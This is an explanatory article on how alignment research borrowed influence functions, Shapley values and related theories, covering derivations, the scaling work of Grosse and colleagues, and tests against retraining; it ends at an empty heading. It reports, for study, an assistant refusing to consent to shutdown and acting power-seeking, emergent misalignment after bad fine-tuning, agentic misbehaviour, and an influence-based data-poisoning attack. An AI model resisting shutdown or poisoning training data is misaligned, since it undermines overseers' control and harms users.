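# Academic theories borrowed by AI alignment research: what transferred and what was lost

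## Which theories were borrowed, and what did each originally answer?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find ways to check that they do. Most of these systems are neural networks, which are functions with adjustable numbers, up to trillions in the largest, that a computer tunes on data until the outputs are good. Several of the field's tools rest on theories that researchers in other disciplines developed for other purposes, in some cases decades before anyone trained a large network. Examples include influence functions from robust statistics, the Shapley value from game theory, singular learning theory from Bayesian statistics, causal diagrams from decision analysis and computer science, mediation analysis from epidemiology, and choice models from psychology and statistics.

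Alignment researchers need such tools because nobody specifies a network's behaviour directly. Developers design the training procedure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, observes that this procedure determines how a model learns but not what it learns. Someone who has to vouch for the trained model would want to know at least five things about it.

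The six borrowed theories apply to five questions in alignment. The first is which training data shaped a given behaviour. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, its developer wants to find the documents responsible. The second is what training selects, since many different networks fit the same data but disagree elsewhere. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of an agent that learned a video game in which a coin was always at the right end of the level. The agent had learned to move right, but nobody could distinguish this from seeking the coin until the coin was somewhere else. The third question is what a system has reason to influence. Levine points out that a recommender scored on the time people spend on a platform can do well with content that leaves them angry or addicted. Developers also want to know which internal part of a network caused an output and, before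 any of this, what people want from the system. Influence functions and the Shapley value both apply to the question about training data, and the other four theories each apply to one of the remaining questions.

### The shared concepts

A very small model can introduce most of the vocabulary. Suppose there are three measurements, 1, 2 and 6, and the model predicts all of them with a single adjustable number w, its only *parameter*. The *loss* measures how badly the model fits its data, and training adjusts w to reduce it. Here the loss can be the average squared error, which is about 13.7 at w = 0 and reaches its minimum, about 4.7, at w = 3, the mean of the measurements.

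The *gradient* is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. At w = 0 it is −6, so the loss falls as w grows. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), the usual training method, uses a random batch of the data at each step. If it draws only the 6, it computes a slope of −12 and, with a step size of 0.1, moves w up to 1.2. If it draws the 1 next, it moves w down to 1.16. The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves around a parameter setting. With one parameter, it is a single number, here 2.

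Now suppose the model has two parameters, a and b, and predicts with their product. The pairs (1, 3) and (1.5, 2) give identical predictions, as does every other pair whose product is 3. The loss is flat along that whole curve, so the Hessian has a direction of zero curvature and no inverse. Statisticians call a model like this *singular*, and realistic neural networks are singular too. This is a problem for influence functions, whose classical formula requires the inverse of the Hessian. Singular learning theory exists because the older large-sample theory of Bayesian statistics requires an isolated, bowl-shaped minimum, which singular models lack.

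SGD settles on a single value, w = 3, whereas a Bayesian statistician gives every possible value of w a weight. She starts with a distribution that reflects which values seemed plausible beforehand, then updates it with the data to get the *posterior*, her distribution over parameters after seeing the data. If measurement errors have a standard deviation of 3 and all values of w looked equally plausible at the start, the posterior is a bell curve centred on 3 with a standard deviation of about 1.7.

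The *leave-one-out effect* of a training example is the change in a model's behaviour from retraining it without that example. Dropping the 6 lowers the best w from 3 to 1.5, so the effect is −1.5. This is easy to compute for three measurements, but a large network would need one full training run per example.

The causal theories need three more terms. A *structural causal model* is a set of equations giving each variable as a function of its direct causes and background noise. In a model of a fire alarm, there is smoke if there is a fire or someone runs a smoke machine, and the alarm rings if there is smoke and the battery is charged. An *intervention* replaces one of these equations and leaves the rest alone. Levine uses smoke to show that intervening differs from observing, since seeing smoke makes a fire more likely but producing it with a machine need not. A *counterfactual* concerns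 one case that has already happened. For example, if there was a fire last night, nobody ran the smoke machine, and the alarm rang, we can ask whether it would have rung without the fire. We can infer from the ringing that the battery was charged. We then keep that fact, remove the fire, and work through the equations again, which gives no smoke and therefore no alarm.

The terms "counterfactual" and "intervention" also apply outside the theories called "causal". The leave-one-out effect is a counterfactual about a training run, and a researcher who overwrites a value inside a running network performs an intervention.

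### Where the six theories came from

Influence functions come from statistics, although people sometimes call them a Stanford invention. Koh and Liang (2017) brought the method into modern machine learning from Stanford with *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, which calls it "a classic technique from robust statistics". The paper traces the method's use for diagnosing data to work by the statistician R. Dennis Cook and others in the 1970s and 1980s, and lists a few machine learning uses before its own, from 2004 on. Hampel, who wrote his doctoral thesis on robust estimation at Berkeley in 1968, gave the idea its standard form in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974). *Machine Learning Assessment* (2019) dates a close relative, Louis Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife, to 1972.

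Hampel also had a different purpose, which was to judge estimators. As *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains the idea, the statistician shifts the distribution behind the data slightly towards one observation and works out, to first order, how far the estimate moves. If the 6 in the example becomes 600, the mean jumps from 3 to 201 while the median stays at 2, which is a reason to distrust the mean when data may contain gross errors. Koh and Liang took the estimator as given and used the same derivative to judge the data points. Their first check was also much larger, with 55,000 training examples and 7,840 parameters, compared with the 24 observations and 10 parameters that Cook and Sanford Weisberg worked with in 1980.

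Shapley introduced the Shapley value in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953). Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an evaluation, made in advance, of a player's prospects in a game. Shapley later described it, in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), as what a player can expect to add to a coalition formed at random. Using it in machine learning requires deciding what counts as a player. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, chose the input features behind a single prediction, whereas Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, chose the training examples. Lundberg and Lee credit three earlier methods that already computed Shapley values for features, so the borrowing predates their paper, which unified existing methods.

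Of the borrowed theories, singular learning theory stayed closest to its original subject. In *Algebraic Analysis for Non-regular Learning Machines* (1999), Watanabe studied layered learning machines whose parameters cannot be uniquely determined from data, so the theory was about this general kind of model from the beginning. He published a fuller article, *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines*, in 2001, and a book in 2009 that researchers often cite as the source. Wei, Murfet and colleagues argued for applying the theory to deep networks in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*. The paper is cited with two dates because the preprint appeared in 2020 and the journal version in 2023.

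Causal diagrams have two origins. The decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed influence diagrams to show what a decision-maker controls, what she knows when she chooses, and what she values. Their 1981 paper is often cited from a 1984 collection. In a 1995 article and his 2000 book *Causality*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave rules for working out the effect of an intervention from a causal graph. From 2019 onwards, Tom Everitt and colleagues combined the two approaches to analyse the incentives of AI agents.

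Pearl also contributed to mediation analysis. In 1992, James Robins and Sander Greenland asked in an epidemiology journal how much of an exposure's effect passes through an intermediate variable, as when a drug prevents heart attacks partly by lowering blood pressure. Pearl gave general definitions of such indirect effects in 2001. In 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues applied these definitions to language models, treating the network's internal units as the intermediate variables.

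Choice models are the oldest of the six. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to place stimuli on a scale using only people's judgments of which of two was greater. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their formula for ranking items from paired comparisons, although the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had used the same formula for chess tournaments in 1929. Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from an axiom about choice. Paul Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 to train a *reward model*, a network that scores behaviour, on people's comparisons of short video clips.

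| Theory | Original question | Founding work | Work that carried it into machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | How far does an estimate move if the data shift slightly towards one observation? | Hampel, 1974 | Koh and Liang, 2017 |
| Shapley value | What is taking part in a game worth to each player? | Shapley, 1953 | Lundberg and Lee, 2017, for features; Ghorbani and Zou, 2019, for training examples |
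| Singular learning theory | How does Bayesian learning behave when different parameters give the same predictions? | Watanabe, 1999 | Wei, Murfet and colleagues, 2020 |
| Causal diagrams | What should a decision-maker do, and what would an intervention change? | Howard and Matheson, 1981; Pearl, 1995 and 2000 | Everitt and colleagues, 2019 |
| Mediation analysis | How much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable? | Robins and Greenland, 1992; Pearl, 2001 | Vig and colleagues, 2020 |
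| Choice models | What scale of values lies behind people's comparisons? | Thurstone, 1927; Bradley and Terry, 1952; Luce, 1959 | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 |

### What can transfer

Researchers who borrow a theory can take over a definition, a theorem with its guarantee, a method of computation, or only a vocabulary, and they can take any of these without the others.

Definitions usually transfer well, but some need modification. A Shapley value requires a set of participants and a score for every subset of them. Ghorbani and Zou treat training examples as the participants and score each subset by the performance of a model trained on it. The classical influence function is harder to transfer. It is the derivative of the best-fitting parameters as one example gains weight, and if a whole curve of parameters fits equally well, there is no single best fit to differentiate. For networks,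 Koh and Liang approximate the loss with a convex quadratic around the point where training stopped, adding a small damping term to the Hessian where necessary. This is sensible, but the result is not quite the classical influence function.

The method of computation may come from a different field than the definition. Koh and Liang took their definition from statistics and their fast algorithms from numerical optimization. Ghorbani and Zou extended existing sampling methods for the Shapley value, which average over random orders of joining, and added a shortcut specific to machine learning. Further examples help less and less as the training set grows, so the computation can stop early and count the remaining contributions as zero. The truncated estimate only approximately has the properties that Shapley proved for the exact value.

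Borrowing only a theory's vocabulary transfers very little of the theory. Suppose a researcher finds a *probe*, a simple function of a network's internal values, that predicts whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Levine warns that the probe may reflect only a correlation, and that showing the network uses the information requires intervening on the network. A researcher who says without intervening that these values cause the network to write "are" instead of "is" has borrowed the word "cause" without the method needed to justify it, though the word may still suggest a good experiment.

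A theorem transfers only if its assumptions hold in the new setting. Ghorbani and Zou's case meets this requirement easily because they assume nothing about how the data arose, not even that the examples are independent, and they treat the learning algorithm as a black box. Shapley's uniqueness result therefore carries over to neural networks. Any valuation that meets Ghorbani and Zou's three conditions must be the Shapley value, up to a constant factor. The conditions are that an example that never changes the score gets zero, that examples with equal contributions get equal values, and that values add up when scores do. No proof can settle whether a developer should want a valuation with these properties.

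Watanabe built his theorem to hold for models with flat directions, where the classical theory fails. But it describes the posterior, so, as Levine notes, it is exact for Bayesian learning and does not directly cover SGD.

Influence functions fare worst on this count. The guarantee that they approximate leave-one-out retraining assumes that training has reached the minimum of a twice-differentiable, strictly convex (bowl-shaped) loss. Neural networks generally don't meet these conditions. Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee applies only to large samples. With the three measurements above, the influence function predicts that dropping the 6 lowers w by 1, but the true drop is 1.5. The gap disappears only as the number of measurements grows. Koh and Liang acknowledged the broken assumptions and tested the predictions by removing training examples and retraining, which is the kind of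 evidence a tool needs when its theorem no longer applies.

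## How does an influence function trace a model's output to its training data?

To judge estimators, Hampel summarised each one by the largest influence that any single observation could have on it. This is infinite for the mean and, for typical data, finite for the median. In a 1977 article on linear regression, Cook used influence to judge the observations instead. Suppose a statistician fits a straight line to a cluster of points plus one point far out to the right. The far point can pull the line so close to itself that its error is small, and a search for large errors will miss it. Cook proposed measuring how far all the fitted values move when the statistician deletes the point, a measure now called Cook's distance. In linear regression, the statistician can compute it exactly from the original fit.

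Neural networks have no such exact shortcut, so the influence function replaces the deletion with a derivative.

### Deriving the formula

Write R(w) for the average loss over n training examples at parameters w, and ŵ for the parameters that minimise it. Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε. If L(z, w) is the loss on z alone, training would look for the minimum of

R(w) + ε L(z, w)

We write ŵ(ε) for this new minimum. The notation assumes that the minimum is unique, which is false if all the parameters along a curve give the same lowest loss.

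At a minimum the slope is zero, so

∇R(ŵ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, ŵ(ε)) = 0

The derivation assumes that training has run to convergence. Developers usually stop earlier, partly to save money and partly to avoid overfitting. The slope is then not zero even at ε = 0, and further training would move the parameters for reasons unrelated to z.

The next step is to differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term changes because the parameters move, and the Hessian H converts that movement into a change of slope. The second term contributes the gradient of z:

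H · dŵ/dε + ∇L(z, ŵ) = 0

Solving for the rate of change requires H to have an inverse:

dŵ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, ŵ)

The gradient is the pull of z on the parameters, and H⁻¹ turns the pull into a movement. Where the loss curves steeply, the other examples hold the parameters in place. Where it is nearly flat, a small pull moves them a long way, and in an exactly flat direction the formula divides by zero. (The Bayesian influence function avoids the inverse by using samples from a distribution over parameters.)

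An alignment researcher usually cares about an output more than about parameters. Let f(w) be the quantity of interest, or *query*, such as the log-probability that a language model gives to a particular reply. By the chain rule,

df/dε = −∇f(ŵ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, ŵ)

An influence score compares two gradients, one from the query and one from the training example z, after adjusting for curvature. Removing z takes away its weight of 1/n, so the predicted effect of removal is the score times −1/n.

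For example, a model might predict the measurements 1, 2, 3 and 10 with a single number w, using the average squared error as its loss. The best w is the mean, 4. The Hessian is 2, and the gradient of the loss on the 10 is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12. The influence of the 10 is 12/2 = 6, its distance from the mean, which matches Hampel's result for the mean. Multiplying by −1/4 gives the predicted change in w from removing the 10, which is −1.5. The actual change is −2, since the mean falls from 4 to 2.

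The estimate falls short by 0.5 because the formula keeps the Hessian at 2 after a measurement is removed. Each of the four measurements contributes a quarter of the curvature, so removing one lowers the Hessian to 1.5. With that value, the same calculation gives exactly −2. For a mean, the true change is always n/(n − 1) times the estimate, which is a third more with four measurements but only about a tenth of a percent more with a thousand.

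The gap can be wider for a query. Suppose the query is the squared error on a new measurement of 5. Its gradient at w = 4 is −2, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will raise this error by 3. The error actually rises by 8, from 1 to 9. The calculation has replaced a second curve, the query's error, with a straight line, which is inaccurate for a change in w this large.

### Koh and Liang's version for machine learning

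For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian in the formula has a trillion entries, and inverting it is even harder than writing it down. Koh and Liang avoid doing either by using an algorithm that Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994, which multiplies the Hessian by any chosen vector with about as much computation as one gradient takes. These products are enough to approximate H⁻¹ times a vector. To see how, suppose H is the single number 0.5. Its inverse, 2, is the sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, in which each term is the one before it times (1 − H). The same series works for a matrix after suitable scaling, and each new term needs one multiplication by H. Koh and Liang estimate each multiplication from a single randomly drawn training example, a method they took from Agarwal and colleagues.

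Multiplying H⁻¹ by the query's gradient first saves computation, because the result can be reused for every training example. Each example then requires only its own gradient and a dot product, whereas retraining requires a full run per example.

For their main check, they trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier with a convex loss, on images of handwritten digits and picked an image it got wrong. They took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on that error and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. They repeated the test on a small convolutional network that had not converged after 500,000 steps, adding damping because its Hessian was not positive definite. The correlation over the 100 most influential images was still 0.86.

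This was a fairly easy test of influence functions on a neural network, because the model had only 2,616 parameters. Koh and Liang also started each retraining run from the already trained parameters and ran it for 30,000 steps, which probably kept the new network close to the old one, where a derivative-based estimate is most accurate. Later researchers found the estimates inaccurate for modern networks.

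Koh and Liang then trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 children from the training data. Three of the remaining four had returned, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. When they traced one of these errors, they found that the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The model's coefficients did not clearly reveal the problem. They also flipped the labels of 10% of the emails in a spam dataset and ranked each email by its influence on the model's loss on that same email. Checking the emails in that order repaired the data faster than starting with the emails that had the highest loss.

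"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" also used influence for an attack, finding changes to training images, too small to see, that would make a dog-or-fish classifier fail on a chosen test image. Altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to do this for 57% of the test images that the model had classified correctly, and altering ten was enough for all but one.

These applications all used convex models. The image classifier was a large network, but Koh and Liang froze all but its top layer, so training it was equivalent to logistic regression. The demonstrations therefore show what influence functions can do where the theory mostly holds. The attack depends even less on the theory, because Koh and Liang retrained the model after every alteration and could check directly whether the attack worked.

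### Reaching 52 billion parameters

By 2022, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to Anthropic language models with up to 52 billion.

Grosse and colleagues first changed what the number estimates. Following 2022 work by Bae and others, they start from the parameters where training stopped, whether or not it converged, and consider fitting z slightly better, with one penalty for changing the model's predictions on the training data and another for moving the parameters. This problem is well defined even if the network hasn't finished training. Its formula looks like the classical one, but uses a damped approximation of the Hessian that always has an inverse. However, it no longer estimates the effect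 of retraining without z, and they leave open how well the new quantity reflects what happens in training.

The calculation still required inverting an enormous matrix. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a technique from research on faster training, made this feasible. It treats each layer of the network separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its part of the matrix has 16 trillion entries. But for any one token (a word or piece of a word), the gradient of a weight is the value entering the weight times the error signal at its output. If these two vary independently, the layer's part of the matrix can be computed from a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix for the inputs and a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix for the error signals. Together these have 17 million entries, and a computer can invert them easily.

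The independence assumption is only roughly true, so EK-FAC adds the "eigenvalue correction" in its name. It keeps the directions in parameter space given by the two small matrices but remeasures the curvature along each one from the full gradients. Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with the stochastic method that Koh and Liang used. The two methods agreed about equally well with the redefined target, both on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters, but EK-FAC was far faster when there were several queries. They did not compare EK-FAC with retraining, which they considered too computationally demanding.

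Once the inverse was handled, the training data became the bottleneck. Computing a gradient for every passage in the corpus would take as much computation as training the model. One solution was to keep only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This filter needs little computation, but it discards passages that resemble the query in meaning but not in wording, which are the interesting ones for studying how a model generalises. The alternative was to scan part of the corpus without a filter and compare each passage's gradient with those of many queries at once, after compressing the query gradients to fit them into memory. This scan covered at least 10 million passages, still only a fraction of the corpus, so it probably missed some passages more influential than those it found.

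### Abstraction and word order

In the best-known query, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning. In the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages had little to do with this exchange. One was about Israeli coalition politics and contained the words "continue existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages included a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's crew part from the computer Hal, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

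Grosse and colleagues found the same shift for other queries. For a school arithmetic problem about selling clips, one of the most influential passages for the smallest model was a legal text about elevator clips, while the top passages for the largest model worked through mathematics. They also translated two queries into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English passages that most influenced the original queries had almost no influence on the translations, but this influence increased with model size.

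These examples are somewhat cleaner than the raw output. Passages whose influence came from only a few tokens often looked irrelevant, and the researchers usually left out the most extreme ones. They did not know whether these passages were errors or real effects.

A developer usually can't trace a bad reply to a single training document. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of scanned passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. For the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted on the largest model, no passage had an influence above 1, the level at which one extra copy would multiply the reply's probability by about 2.7. For famous quotations, however, the most influential passages contained the quotation itself.

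When the assistant had talked like a power-seeking AI, the most influential training passages for the largest model studied were almost all articles about the dangers of powerful AI. Grosse and colleagues took this as support for the view that the model imitates such descriptions, and as weak evidence against sophisticated planning. The finding only concerns what a model learns in pretraining, because they analysed models before the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. These models were also smaller than the one that had given the replies.

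*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* reports that influence is surprisingly sensitive to word order. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", with the name as the part to predict, the influential passages consistently mentioned the office before the name. The paper tests this with artificial passages about a fictional president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia. Rewording a passage left its influence high as long as the name came last. Putting the name first cut the influence sharply, and deleting the office from the reversed sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Translation showed the same effect. For an English-to-Mandarin query, one passage's influence fell from 0.116 to 0.030 when the Mandarin came first, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text by itself.

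They suggest that a network's lower layers represent words it has already read and its upper layers represent words it is about to predict, so an update to one representation need not reach the other. They also warn that an influence function only measures sensitivity near the final parameters, so a model might learn to reverse such facts over the course of training without the method detecting it.

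### Influence functions since 2023

In its summary of the 2023 study, Anthropic named fine-tuning as the next target because the company's alignment methods work at that stage. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the method to trace a fine-tuned model's output back to its pretraining data. The paper also examines a shortcut taken by Grosse and colleagues, who had ignored the attention layers, which move information between tokens. In a small transformer, ignoring these layers lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523. The paper does not consider this loss substantial, although it is about a seventh of the score.

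In *Concept Influence* (2026), Kowal, Paulo and colleagues at FAR.AI, EleutherAI and the University of Toronto changed the query instead. They argue that tracing a single reply favours training examples with similar wording, while developers usually want to find the source of a general trait. So they replaced the reply's gradient with the gradient of a direction in the network's internal values that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". They tested this on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. After fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad, they removed the highest-scoring examples and trained again. Another language model then rated how evil the results were. Removing the examples lowered this rating in every case, and the new method worked best.

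Anthropic's 2025 work *Persona Vectors* contains a related method that needs less computation. It measures how far a training reply would push the network's internal values along the trait's direction, compared with the model's existing reply. Kowal and colleagues derive it from their formula by substituting the identity matrix for both the Hessian and a matrix that links the two inputs. Those are large substitutions, so the shortcut is justified mainly by how well it works in practice. It took 142 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for an ordinary influence function and 57 for a cruder version. According to FAR.AI's summary of *Concept Influence*, such approximations stay competitive when the training data and the evaluation are closely matched.

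Anthropic has also looked for the source of a behaviour with training experiments. To find out why Claude models misbehaved in tests where they acted as agents, it ran a scaled-down version of its later training stages on a smaller model. The misbehaviour fell only slightly and soon levelled off. Anthropic now largely blames its earlier alignment training, which was mostly chat data without tool use.

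Other groups have used influence functions to find where a model learned a fact. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Laura Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and found documents supporting a given fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases. Tyler Chang and colleagues found that a plain keyword search was better than their influence method at retrieving passages that state a fact. This isn't necessarily evidence against influence functions, since a passage can state a fact without being the one the model learned it from.

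Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test that deals with this problem. They trained one model on the full training data and another on the same data without any example that had a certain property, such as the construction in "The boy hurt himself". If only the first model handled the construction correctly, it must have learned it from the removed examples, and an influence function should rank those highly. Such retraining takes a lot of compute even for modest models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which also applies influence functions to grammar, reports about 5,700 GPU-hours for its checks. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three versions of the method on GPT-2-type models. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the property, and the proportion that did varied with the phenomenon, the model's size and the version of the method.

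## Do influence scores predict what happens when a network is retrained?

People usually read an influence score as an estimate of how a model's predictions would change if it were retrained without a given training example. Koh and Liang presented it as a way to get that estimate with little compute. The estimates are good for logistic regression but often poor for neural networks, and researchers disagree about whether the neural network scores are simply wrong or are decent estimates of something other than retraining.

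### Flat directions, negative curvature and damping

The influence formula assumes that training has run to completion, which is rare for networks, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. The eigenvalues of the Hessian measure the curvature along its main directions, and in a trained network many are typically close to zero and some are negative. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reports a smallest eigenvalue of about −5 for a ResNet, a common type of image classifier. Where the curvature is negative, the formula's prediction has the wrong sign, implying that giving an example more weight makes the model fit that example worse.

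The usual fix is damping, which adds a small number λ to every eigenvalue before inverting the Hessian. In the same ResNet experiments, λ was around 0.0001. This prevents division by zero, but the formula still multiplies an example's pull by about 10,000 in an exactly flat direction, and an eigenvalue of −5 stays almost unchanged. A λ above 5 would make every eigenvalue positive, but it would also cut the predicted movement along a direction with a curvature of 1 to less than a sixth of its undamped value. Some researchers use the Gauss–Newton Hessian, an approximation that leaves out the curvature of the network itself and, for the usual loss functions, has no negative eigenvalues. It can still have flat directions, so it also needs damping.

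Damping also changes what the score estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, point out that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty to the training objective, (λ/2)‖w − ŵ‖², which grows as the parameters w move away from their trained values ŵ. In the earlier example with the measurements 1, 2, 3 and 10, removing the 10 lowered w by 2, and the undamped formula predicted a fall of 1.5. With λ = 2, the curvature in the formula doubles and the predicted fall halves to 0.75. Solving the penalised problem exactly gives a fall of 0.86. So the damped score is a reasonable estimate of how far w would move under the penalty, but a bad estimate of how far it moves in retraining, which has no such penalty.

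### Early tests against retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared the scores with the results of retraining on networks of increasing size. They started with Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and a network small enough that they could compute the Hessian exactly. After removing an example, they retrained for 7,500 steps from the trained parameters. They then measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of examples, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.97 when the network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layers from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Approximate inversion of the Hessian can't explain these low correlations,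 since the inverse was exact.

They also repeated Koh and Liang's check on handwritten digits, with a similar network of 2,600 parameters. For the 100 training images with the highest scores, the scores again agreed well with the effects of retraining if the network had weight decay. Agreement was much worse for images with lower scores. It also varied with the test image, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.92 for the top-scoring training images. On the full digit dataset, the rank correlation for the hardest test image fell from 0.87 for the small network to 0.22 for the 50-layer ResNet-50. The results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, were less consistent. Several networks kept correlations above 0.6, and some had higher correlations without weight decay.

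On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations between influence scores and the effects of retraining were below 0.15. This is weak evidence against influence functions, because retraining can change the loss even when no image is removed. When Basu and colleagues trained the original network for two more passes over all the data, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.68. Changes of that size could hide the effect of removing a single image.

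### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues divided the discrepancy between influence scores and retraining into five parts. They measured each part as the difference between two networks' outputs, and varied the conditions for a small network trained on handwritten digits.

| Part of the discrepancy | Cause | What changed its size |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from scratch, but the formula describes the area around the trained parameters | Grew as they removed more examples |
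| Proximity gap | Damping holds the parameters near their trained values | Grew with damping |
| Non-convergence gap | Retraining also continues the training that had stopped early | Shrank with longer training |
| Linearization error | The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line | Shrank with wider networks and more damping, grew as they removed more examples |
| Solver error | Software inverts the Hessian only approximately | Shrank with damping |

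The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps made up most of the discrepancy in every neural network they tested, from small classifiers to a two-layer language model. In the language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest. For logistic regression, all five parts were small. The warm-start result conflicts with an earlier check by Basu and colleagues, who found that retraining from scratch and retraining from the trained parameters gave similar results.

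Bae and colleagues don't regard these three gaps as errors, because each is a difference between the solutions to two different problems. They wrote down the problem that the formula comes closest to solving and named its solution the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let wₛ be the parameters where training stopped, and yᵢ(w) the network's output for training example i. For the removal of example z, the PBRF is the w that minimises

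(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(yᵢ(w), yᵢ(wₛ)) − (1/n) L(z, w) + (λ/2)‖w − wₛ‖²

Subtracting the loss on z cancels the weight that z had in training. The penalty at the end is the damping, which keeps the parameters close to where they were. D is a Bregman divergence, which keeps the network's predictions on the training data close to what they were:

Dᵢ(y, yₛ) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yₛ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yₛ)·(y − yₛ)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i as a function of the output. The divergence is the height of the loss curve at the new output y above its tangent at the old output yₛ. It is zero if the output stays the same, and it is never negative for the usual loss functions. For squared error, it is the squared distance between the two outputs.

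If z stays in the data, the best w for this objective is wₛ, so the PBRF treats the network as fully trained however early training stopped. Suppose training on 1, 2, 3 and 10 stopped at w = 3. Retraining to the end without the 2 gives w = 4.67, but most of this rise would have happened anyway, because finishing training with the 2 still in the data gives w = 4. With λ = 2, the PBRF is 3.14, and the influence formula gives 3.13.

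Bae and colleagues tested this on networks by removing one random training example at a time, 20 times for each network, and measuring the change in test loss. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, the correlation of influence scores was 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF, −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from scratch, and −0.28 to 0.51 with retraining from the trained parameters. The low retraining correlations are not directly comparable with those from Basu and colleagues, who tested the examples with the highest scores. A random example probably has a tiny effect, which is harder to rank.

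Influence scores agree with the PBRF partly because the PBRF has the formula's damping and starting point built into it. The agreement does show that the straight-line approximation and the inversion are mostly accurate. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF can replace retraining for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples, which seems right, since a developer can check whether each flagged example is mislabelled. But a developer who wants to know what the model would have been like if a document had never been in the training data still needs the effect of retraining.

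### Predictions that fade as training continues

Schioppa and colleagues gave a different diagnosis, proving that the formula doesn't need a convex loss. If the trained network is at a stationary point, where the slope of the loss is zero, and the Hessian has an inverse, slightly changing the weight on one example creates a new stationary point nearby, and the formula correctly gives the direction to it. They hold the parameters fixed along flat directions and apply the formula only along the others. However, retraining isn't guaranteed to end at this nearby point.

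They therefore followed the whole training run. Let sₜ be the derivative of the parameters at step t with respect to the extra weight on z, gₜ the gradient of the loss on z at that step, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. In SGD, their result amounts to

sₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) sₜ − ηgₜ

The last term is the direct effect of z at this step, and the matrix in brackets carries forward the effects from earlier steps. TracIn, a popular method from 2020, adds up the direct effects from each step but leaves out this matrix, as if a change at one step had no effect on later steps.

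With a learning rate of 0.01, a small change in the parameters along a direction with a curvature of 5 shrinks by a factor of 0.95 at each step, leaving less than 1% after 100 steps. Along a direction with a curvature of −5, the factor is 1.05, and the change grows about 130-fold. Two runs that differ only in the weight of one example can therefore drift so far apart that a derivative no longer describes the difference between them. Schioppa and colleagues found that the derivative grew faster than linearly with the number of steps. In experiments with ResNet and the language model BERT, influence scores became less accurate as training continued, even when both runs used the same random choices.

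Schioppa and colleagues conclude that an influence score can predict the effect of briefly fine-tuning on reweighted data, but in general not the effect of full retraining. This fits with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), since Bae and colleagues note that damping acts much like taking a limited number of steps from the trained parameters. The finding also suggests a way to correct wrong predictions, which Schioppa and colleagues did in language and image models by taking a few extra training steps on the influential examples.

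### Differentiating through the training run

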